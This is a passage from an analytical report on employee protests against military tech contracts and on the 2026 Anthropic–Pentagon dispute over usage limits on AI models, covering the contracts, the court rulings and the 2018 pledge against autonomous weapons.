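Hanwha also kept working with KAIST. Lee's *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* describes a three-year agreement from August 2020. In 2023 a sister company, Hanwha Aerospace, opened a centre at KAIST to help military vehicles drive themselves over rough ground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*.

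Some of the newer projects come closer to what the boycotters feared. By 2025 a KAIST centre was working with the missile maker LIG Nex1 on swarms for surveillance, reconnaissance and interception, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate on Establishment and Operation*. That July KAIST also joined a Hanwha Systems air defence programme. The programme's planned software would analyse threats and help commanders choose weapons, according to the same newspaper's *Hanwha Systems Forms Academia-Industry Partnership for "Sovereign AI" Development*. This sounds like targeting support, which Shin never ruled out.

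There is no public evidence that KAIST broke its promise. But nobody was responsible for checking, and the letter never defined "meaningful human control". Many signatories thought they would have to monitor KAIST's work themselves. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, told Hsu that without a cancelled contract this outcome was "the best we could hope for". His view is more accurate than the headline of Hsu's article, according to which the boycott terminated the project.

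The boycott may have had one lasting effect inside the university. Jun's *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI* (2018) reported that by June 2018 KAIST had set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak at a workshop. But a KAIST group had been studying AI ethics since 2016, so the subcommittee was not a complete change of direction.

### Microsoft's Army headset

In November 2018 Microsoft won a $479 million Army contract to turn its HoloLens augmented-reality goggles into a combat headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). The headset would overlay maps and other information on a soldier's view, add night vision, and show the picture from the soldier's weapon sight. The soldier would still aim and fire, so it was not an autonomous weapon. But under the contract the headset was meant to provide "increased lethality", which some employees understood to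 mean making soldiers better at killing.

They published a letter in February 2019 with three demands, which BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* reprinted in full:

- cancel the headset contract
- stop developing all weapons technology, and publish an acceptable use policy that makes this clear
- appoint an independent ethics board with the power to enforce the policy

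The letter's best argument was about consent. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said that employees with ethical objections could move to other work. The signers replied that many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, thinking it would help architects or surgeons, so they could not have asked to leave a project they didn't know would be used for weapons.

The employees had little leverage. They did not threaten to resign, and only about 0.2% of Microsoft's staff of over 130,000 had signed within days, based on the organisers' count of more than 250 in Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*. Microsoft had also withstood a similar dispute in 2018, when it declined to cancel a contract with the US immigration enforcement agency.

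Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, refused the following Monday, saying the company would not "withhold technology from institutions that we have elected in democracies". He added that the decision wasn't about what 100 people wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Responds to HoloLens Military Training Concerns* (2019).

Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019) objected that "withhold" was the wrong word, because Microsoft was building a new product for the Army, not deciding whether to sell an existing one. It also argued that a supplier has to consider how its customer will use a weapon, because even an elected government can do terrible things. Both points are sound, but they don't settle whether Microsoft should have built the headset, since the article also allows that better displays might help soldiers tell civilians from combatants.

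Fortune (2021) reported that in March 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets for more than 120,000 soldiers, in a deal that Microsoft valued at up to $21.88 billion over ten years. That maximum was about 46 times the value of the contract the employees had opposed.

Soldiers' problems with the headset hurt the project more than the letter had. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had never defined how many users had to accept the headset for it to count as a success. The auditors warned that the Army could waste the whole $21.88 billion. Early versions gave users headaches, eyestrain and nausea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025). The Army bought 10,000 of them in 2022 and 2023, a small fraction of what it had planned.

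In February 2025 Microsoft asked to hand the headset contract to Anduril, and the Army approved the transfer in April. The Army also cancelled the next test and decided not to field any version of the headset, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, told Breaking Defense that Microsoft would transfer employees and intellectual property along with the hardware. Microsoft stayed on as the project's preferred cloud supplier, according to Data Center Dynamics.

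The protesters' letter should not be credited with Microsoft's decision to drop the headset. Microsoft did what they had asked, but six years later, and the Army's reasons for giving up on the product are well documented. Microsoft's public policy had not changed either.

The Army still wants a headset. DefenseScoop's *Army awards more than $350M in contracts for Soldier Borne Mission Command* (2025) reported that Anduril received $159 million and Rivet, a start-up, $195 million to build prototypes of a replacement. Elbit Systems of America later joined them. Army Rangers tried Anduril's version, which uses glasses developed with Meta and Oakley, in August 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). An Anduril executive said a production award could come in fiscal 2028, about nine years after Microsoft's first contract.

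If Microsoft had agreed to the employees' demands in 2019, the Army would have had to find a new prime contractor, which could have caused a delay of a year or more. But the Army might also have avoided a product that made soldiers sick, so it isn't obvious that Microsoft's withdrawal would have left the military worse off.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. That October The Guardian published an open letter from employees asking both companies to withdraw from the contract and cut their ties with the Israeli military. More than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it anonymously because they feared retaliation. Pi and colleagues use the campaign as an example of anticipatory protest, in which workers object before the technology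 has caused immediate harm.

The campaigners had less leverage than in the Maven protests. An anonymous signatory can't credibly threaten to resign. Israel had also hired two suppliers, so employees at one company could not have stopped the work alone.

On 16 April 2024 Google employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including in the office of the cloud chief, Thomas Kurian. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the campaigners' count. It had treated the Maven protesters far more leniently. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in the disruption, but the campaigners said some had only been bystanders.

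Google also maintained that Nimbus was not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work related to weapons or intelligence. We can't tell from this statement about the contract's purpose what the Israeli military does with the servers.

The Nimbus contract reportedly bars Google from halting services because of a boycott, so Google might have been unable to give in to the protests even if it had wanted to. In October 2025 The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, partly from leaked finance ministry documents, that Google and Amazon also could not suspend or restrict Israel's access if its use broke their ordinary terms of service. Google has said that Nimbus customers must follow its terms. If the leaked documents are accurate, Google could object to a breach but could not cut off service over it.

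Both companies kept the contract, so there was no work for anyone else to take up. But after the protest, employees could see that they might lose their jobs over a sit-in.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft also sold cloud services to the Israeli military, separately from Nimbus. Since 2024, a staff group called No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform) had been demanding that the company end all of these sales. Its members interrupted company events, and Microsoft fired several of them. In May 2025 the company announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

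On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Much of the archive was in a data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company's own business records supported parts of the story, and that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services the unit used.

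The order of events suggests that the news report mattered most. More than a year of staff protest had led to a review and some dismissals, but the cut-off came within seven weeks of the report. Microsoft's rules also helped, because managers could present the decision as enforcing existing terms on one customer, without taking a position on Israel or on military work in general. In 2019 the headset protesters had asked for a public policy that staff could hold Microsoft to. This dispute shows why such a policy is worth having, although nothing suggests that their letter led to the surveillance rule.

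The employees deserve some credit. The reporters relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company. The protests continued after the story appeared, and activists occupied Smith's office in late August. Microsoft dismissed four employees over that month's protests. A few weeks later, it met part of the protesters' demands. The company might have responded more slowly, or less publicly, if its staff had not spoken out.

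Microsoft cut off only particular services to Unit 8200 and continued the rest of its business with the Israeli military. The surveillance probably continued too. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story, well before the cut-off, and that intelligence sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. This doesn't prove that Amazon received the data. Amazon had reportedly given up the right, at least under Nimbus, to cut off services as Microsoft had.

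The same reporters wrote in October 2025 that Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and that its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's terms. Israel may therefore have given the largest contract to the suppliers least able to withdraw from it.

### When did an institution give way?

The table compares these four cases with Maven. "Breach" means the institution was breaking, or helping a customer break, a rule it had already published.

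| Case | Breach | Money at stake | Outside evidence | Barrier to stopping | Concession | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 2018 | None shown | Not public | Newspaper report on the centre | None known | Promise not to build autonomous weapons | Stayed at KAIST |
| Google and Maven, 2018 | None, as Google had no written policy yet | About $15 million over 18 months | Press reports and leaked emails | Contract term until March 2019 | Did not renew | Other suppliers |
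| Microsoft headset, 2019 | None shown | $479 million, later up to $21.88 billion | Public contract documents | Contract in force | None | Stayed until 2025, then Anduril |
| Project Nimbus, 2021 onwards | Disputed | About $1.2 billion between two companies | Press reports and leaked documents | Reported ban on cutting off services | None | Stayed at Google and Amazon |
| Microsoft and Unit 8200, 2025 | Use of Azure for mass surveillance | Not public, but only part of one customer's business | Press investigation | None known | Cut off some services | Reportedly to Amazon |

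The explanation that best fits the pattern is that organizations gave in when they had little to lose by it. KAIST kept its partner and its research, Google lost a small contract, and Microsoft kept most of its business with a customer. The two refusals involved hundreds of millions of dollars or more. We don't know how much money KAIST or Microsoft would have lost, so in those two cases we infer that the loss was small from how little they gave up.

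Whether a company was legally free to leave a contract also seems to matter, but this is harder to separate from how much the contract was worth. Nimbus was large and reportedly impossible to leave. Google was bound to Maven only until the contract expired, and it waited until then to leave. The headset contract also bound Microsoft, but Nadella defended the work on principle and did not say the contract forced the company to continue.

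All three concessions involved outside evidence, but protesters had plenty of it in the other two cases too. It mattered in the Unit 8200 case because it showed something Microsoft said it could not see itself. The headset's purpose was never secret, so managers would have learned nothing new from another news story about it.

KAIST and Google gave way to protests without an identifiable breach, so one was not necessary. A breach may matter more when protesters want a company to act against a customer it intends to keep, because the company can attribute its action to the customer's conduct. Only one of the five cases involved such a demand.

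Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and these were chosen because they were famous. A company that quietly turned down a military contract after a few employees complained would probably never have made the news, and neither would most petitions that managers ignored. The cases also influenced one another. Google's managers had been through Maven before they dealt with the Nimbus sit-ins, and Israeli officials wrote the Nimbus terms after seeing that technology companies could walk away. A better test would be a company that gave up a large, profitable military contract mainly because its staff objected, but that didn't happen in any of the five cases.

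## Can an AI company's rules limit what the military does with its models?

In February 2026 Anthropic risked a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million by refusing to drop two limits on what the military could do with its Claude models. Google gave up far less when it left Maven. The refusal came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rather than from employee protests, and the company wanted to keep selling to the Pentagon. The dispute therefore tests whether a supplier can restrict a military customer and still keep it. So far the answer is mostly no. Anthropic's stand probably improved the wording of a rival's contract, but no public evidence shows that any company's rules have stopped a military operation.

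### How the bans loosened before 2026

Until January 2024, OpenAI's terms of service included a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). TechRadar reported that, according to several OpenAI employees, while the ban was in force the Pentagon was using the models through Microsoft, which had a licence for the technology and applied different policies.

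Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models ruled out military uses, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors. Anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers, so Meta could not have stopped a determined army from using it. The exception mattered more to contractors, who could now use Llama without breaking the licence.

Anthropic wrote a looser policy for government customers. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That version had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

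The Pentagon did not treat those two bans as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All four agreed to help refine their models for areas such as "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", according to contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, thinks this casts doubt on the companies' red lines. The phrase doesn't prove that any company crossed one, since an autonomous system need not be a weapon, but it does show how much military work Anthropic was willing to do.

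### What Anthropic refused

Amodei (2026) explained the two limits in a public statement on 26 February, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. His concern about mass surveillance was that much of it is legal. He wrote that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. This is why the Pentagon's preferred wording mattered. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, regardless of the supplier's own policy, so it could use Claude to analyse records it had legally bought.

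Anthropic set its limit on weapons because Amodei thought current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous ones, though he thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" one day. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. Anthropic's position was much weaker than the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' demand for a ban, because its objection would no longer apply once a model was reliable enough.

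Neither limit covered targeting support, so neither ruled out Claude's reported use in the bombing of Iran. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, and he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

The California court found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and that its usage policy was a "purely contractual limit" which it could not enforce by technical means. The company had to rely on the Pentagon to keep its word. Amodei wrote that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not yet held back the armed forces' use of Claude, so the limits had not visibly prevented anything before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove them.

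### From negotiation to blacklist

The argument began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to lift every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to lift most. From December, Amodei exchanged draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. That order must have left Michael little room to compromise.

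Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the government, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

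DW reported that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in either use of AI that Anthropic had banned: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, accepting the limits would have changed little in practice. The Pentagon objected to letting a supplier impose them. It sent compromise wording, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

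Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and banned every company that does business with the US military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a $200 million agreement. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

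The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The email makes it hard to believe that he saw the company as a saboteur.

### Who took the work?

OpenAI replaced Anthropic almost immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly backed Anthropic's stand on 27 February and announced his company's own deal hours later, according to Fortune (2026). xAI accepted similar terms, and Google signed a deal on 27 April despite its employees' objections.

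On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on classified networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the agreements covered networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon said that having many suppliers would help it avoid depending on one. Oracle (2026) said its agreement was for "lawful use" and mentioned the goal of making the US military "an AI-first fighting force".

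The Pentagon found another company willing to sign within hours, but replacing Claude took much longer. It was still using Claude in late April, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Anthropic had been the first of the leading AI companies to put its models on classified networks, so staff had built work around Claude that they could not quickly move. This reliance gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but it also made Hegseth's complaint about depending on a supplier's terms more credible.

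We don't know how much the blacklisting pushed the eight companies to sign. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had sold cloud services to the Pentagon for years and would probably have signed without a threat. OpenAI was negotiating a bigger role before the deadline. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of its 2025 contract.

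### What the contracts allow

OpenAI published some clauses of its agreement. Google published none, so outsiders know its terms mainly from a report in The Information, which other outlets quoted. The table compares both companies' terms with Anthropic's earlier ones.

| | Anthropic, before the dispute | OpenAI, February and March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Whatever the usage policy did not ban | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
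| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Banned where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | "Not intended" without appropriate human oversight |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | Deliberate domestic surveillance banned, including with bought data | Mass surveillance "not intended" without appropriate human oversight |
| Veto over a particular use | None in the usage policy | None published, but OpenAI could end the contract after a breach | None, by express wording |
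| Safety filters | A monitor that could not block anything | OpenAI controls them | Google must help adjust them on request |
| Can the company see how the model is used? | No | Partly, by its own account | No, according to employees who opposed the deal |

OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons adds no new limit to the Pentagon's existing rules. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon may not use the models to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause prohibits nothing where no rule requires human control, though it lets OpenAI claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon breaks a rule that does.

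The Pentagon could also change its rules. OpenAI says this would make no difference, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing weapons before use gives a date for the one Pentagon directive it cites. But the sentence about human control refers to law and policy in general, without a date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

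OpenAI has a better argument based on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, on a service with safety systems that OpenAI operates, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are also involved. Keeping the models in the cloud should prevent a drone from carrying one and attacking on its own after losing contact with base. But a model on a server could still choose targets and send them to a weapon over a data link, and the arrangement does not prevent targeting support at all.

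Google's clause is broader in one respect, because it mentions target selection. It describes the system as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and adds that the Pentagon "should not" use it for them. The sentence ends "without appropriate human oversight and control", as CGTN (2026) quoted The Information. "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and a court might read it as a hope rather than an obligation. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies only to weapons. If it applies to surveillance too, the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervised it.

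The same contract gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations. Critics quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* concluded that the safeguards were largely symbolic. They seem right about any use the government considers lawful. If the Pentagon did something both sides had called unintended, Google could complain, but it has apparently promised not to stop the Pentagon.

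Control of the safety filters may matter more than any of these promises. A model can refuse a request immediately, even on a network the company cannot see, while a contractual ban works only if somebody discovers the breach and is willing to challenge it. Google must help change its filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own.

One of the contract papers released to The Intercept described OpenAI "mission models" for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was a draft and that it had rejected the wording, but its claim is difficult to check. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The version dated 27 February has a section with the same title, but the government redacted its text.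 OpenAI may well be telling the truth, since a Pentagon spokesman also said that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. Either way, the document suggests that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse.

The government also redacted the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the comparison is unfair to those companies because the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks when The Intercept published its report in September.

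OpenAI wrote that its deal had "more guardrails" than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. That claim has some support. The version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to national security customers had a monitor that scored prompts for risk but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic had stricter bans but fewer means of enforcing them. Amodei disagreed with the comparison, and in a leaked memo to staff he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost a customer. Neither company has published enough to show what the safety layer would actually block.

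### OpenAI renegotiates

The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and only in line with existing law. It did not mention data that the government buys, which was the example Amodei had used. AI researchers and policy experts attacked the deal as soon as OpenAI announced it, and some customers cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. Employees of OpenAI and Google had already urged their companies to keep the same limits as Anthropic in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Altman later admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed".

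On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed to it after "widespread backlash" over surveillance, and that Altman had approached Michael. The protest very probably caused the change, since OpenAI had defended the original clause only two days earlier and the new one addressed the critics' main complaint. It is harder to say which critics mattered, because OpenAI was under pressure from its staff, customers and outside lawyers at the same time, while a rival was winning praise for refusing.

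The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans in the United States. The Pentagon also accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This is a real gain because it appears to forbid something the law allows.

The surveillance ban still has gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow searches aimed at foreigners that also collect information about Americans. The ban opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which the Pentagon could read as banning only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had promised not to use OpenAI's services in intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) without a new agreement. That promise is not in the published clauses, though it may be elsewhere in the contract.

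Whether the new words bind the Pentagon depends partly on whether it signed them. Axios reported that it had not formally done so by 3 March. That week, The Intercept (2026) described Altman's case to the public as "Trust me", because OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract. By September, an OpenAI spokesman was saying that the restrictions were "reflected in our signed agreement". If so, they bind the Pentagon contractually.

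However, only OpenAI could enforce its rules, and the one remedy it has described is ending the contract. It would first have to learn of a breach inside a classified network, which its cleared staff might notice. Its managers would then have to accuse the Pentagon of breaking the agreement, only months after the Pentagon had blacklisted another supplier over a disagreement about terms.

The renegotiation also changed nothing about weapons, including the clause on human control, so the protest against OpenAI had no visible effect on the armed forces' use of AI in combat. The protest did make it harder, at least on paper, to spy on Americans.

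### The court briefs

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Staff of its rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a supporting brief with the federal appeals court in Washington that week and again in April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists briefs from former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, technology trade associations, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, joined another brief. Only one brief on the docket supported the government.

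This coalition was much broader than the one the Google employees had in 2018, partly because many of its members were defending a different principle. A trade association with no view on autonomous weapons may still worry that the government can blacklist a supplier after a contract dispute. The support does not seem to have swayed the appeals court, which ruled for the government.

### Two laws, two rulings

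Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It had to challenge the designation under a 2010 law in federal district court in California, and the one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
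|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | The judge temporarily blocked the designation under the 2010 law, Hegseth's ban on contractors and Trump's order |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The judges refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | California | Anthropic won on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the 2018-law designation by 2 to 1 |
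| 13 October | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael first argued that Anthropic might switch off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model, and relied on its lack of "trust" in a company that had criticised the government in the press.

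Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no legal authority for the boycott by contractors. But the ruling did not require the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI supplier, and the order left it free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Anthropic's lack of control over Claude after delivery was the fact that helped it most in court, but it also prevents the company from enforcing its own policy.

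The D.C. Circuit put more weight on the Pentagon's judgment. In April, MeriTalk reported, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges' concerns apply equally to the models of every company that signed.

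In September, Katsas and Rao held for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of such a risk. The two courts' rulings can both stand for now because they rest on different laws. News reports in August and September that a judge had overturned the designation were only half right, because another designation survived and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

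In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not announced a decision by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are few to base a forecast on. The Pentagon shows no sign of backing down on its own. It reviewed the designation in June and upheld it, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

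### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that voters choose the people who run the armed forces, so those people and the law should decide how the military uses a weapon or a computer program. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who wrote the only brief on the government's side, put the argument more carefully. He wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical software creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

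One disputed incident would support Thayer if it happened as the Pentagon described it. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the red lines. No commander would want to wait for a software company's permission during an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

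Some critics of military AI are also uneasy about companies setting the rules. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept it was worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". She objected to corporate power in general, including a company's power to decide that its safeguards are good enough for targeting.

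Anthropic argues that a seller can decline to sell. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, called the choice of contractor its "prerogative", and offered to help it move to another supplier. He also argued that a model's maker knows best where the model fails. That argument is strong for weapons but weaker for surveillance, where Anthropic objected mainly to the law rather than to Claude's performance.

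The charge that Anthropic wanted a veto doesn't fit well with what Hegseth told Amodei in February. If the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers, Anthropic could withhold its own product but couldn't stop the Pentagon from using another company's. The charge would be fair if Claude were irreplaceable, but then banning Claude made little sense.

In principle, the government has the stronger argument, since a law passed by Congress would apply to every supplier and would not depend on one chief executive's conscience. But in April, Axios reported that Congress was "far from passing" any limits on military AI. Campaigners were asking for some, and one group wanted a "five-second rule" to give a person at least a few seconds to consider each AI-proposed attack. Without such laws, "any lawful use" leaves many of the limits to the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite.

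## Did the signatories of the 2018 pledge keep it?

Demis Hassabis, Jeff Dean and Elon Musk signed the 2018 pledge to stay out of autonomous weapons. Years later, companies where they were leading figures made AI agreements with the Pentagon. Musk has probably broken the pledge. Whether Hassabis and Dean have broken it depends mostly on what counts as "support", which the pledge doesn't define.

### What the signatories promised

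Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pledge promised that they would not develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone else who did. The pledge describes these as weapons "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention".

Participation is fairly easy to identify. An engineer who writes the code that picks a drone's target, for example, is clearly taking part. "Support" is much vaguer. It could mean only deliberate help with a particular weapon, or it could mean that an engineer who improves a general-purpose AI model supports any weapon an army later builds with it, even without knowing that the weapon exists.

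The pledge doesn't cover targeting support or mention general-purpose models, which make up most of what the Pentagon has since bought from AI companies. Work under the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Google, xAI and others breaks the pledge only if it contributes to an autonomous weapon.

The exception for defensive systems is less clear, because the organisers stated it in Conn's launch announcement but not in the text that people signed. Defensive systems are also hard to separate from offensive ones in practice. When OpenAI partnered with Anduril in 2024 to counter enemy drones, some OpenAI employees doubted that the technology would stay purely defensive, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.

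Nobody monitors the signatories, and the pledge has no end date or penalty for breaking it. The signatories said they made the promise because there were no strong international laws. There is still no treaty, so the promise should still apply.

More than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries had signed the pledge at launch. The number of signatures has since about doubled, to 5,218. Signing takes little more than typing a name into a web form, so the total is weak evidence of what the signatories would give up to keep their word.

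| Signatory | Did they keep the pledge? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Probably not | Whether a person approves each target in the drone software his companies worked on |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg | Not decidable from public evidence | Whether the Pentagon uses Gemini in an autonomous weapon, and whether unknowing help is "support" |
| Jeff Dean | Not decidable from public evidence | The same two facts, for the time he stayed at Google after its April 2026 deal |
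| Clearpath Robotics | Not decidable from public evidence | What its military customers, if any, do with its robots |

### Elon Musk

Musk, who signed the pledge, sat on the board of the institute that organised it, according to Meyer (2018) in *Top AI Researchers*. He had also signed a 2015 letter about the dangers of autonomous weapons and a 2017 letter urging the UN to ban them, with the warning "We do not have long to act."

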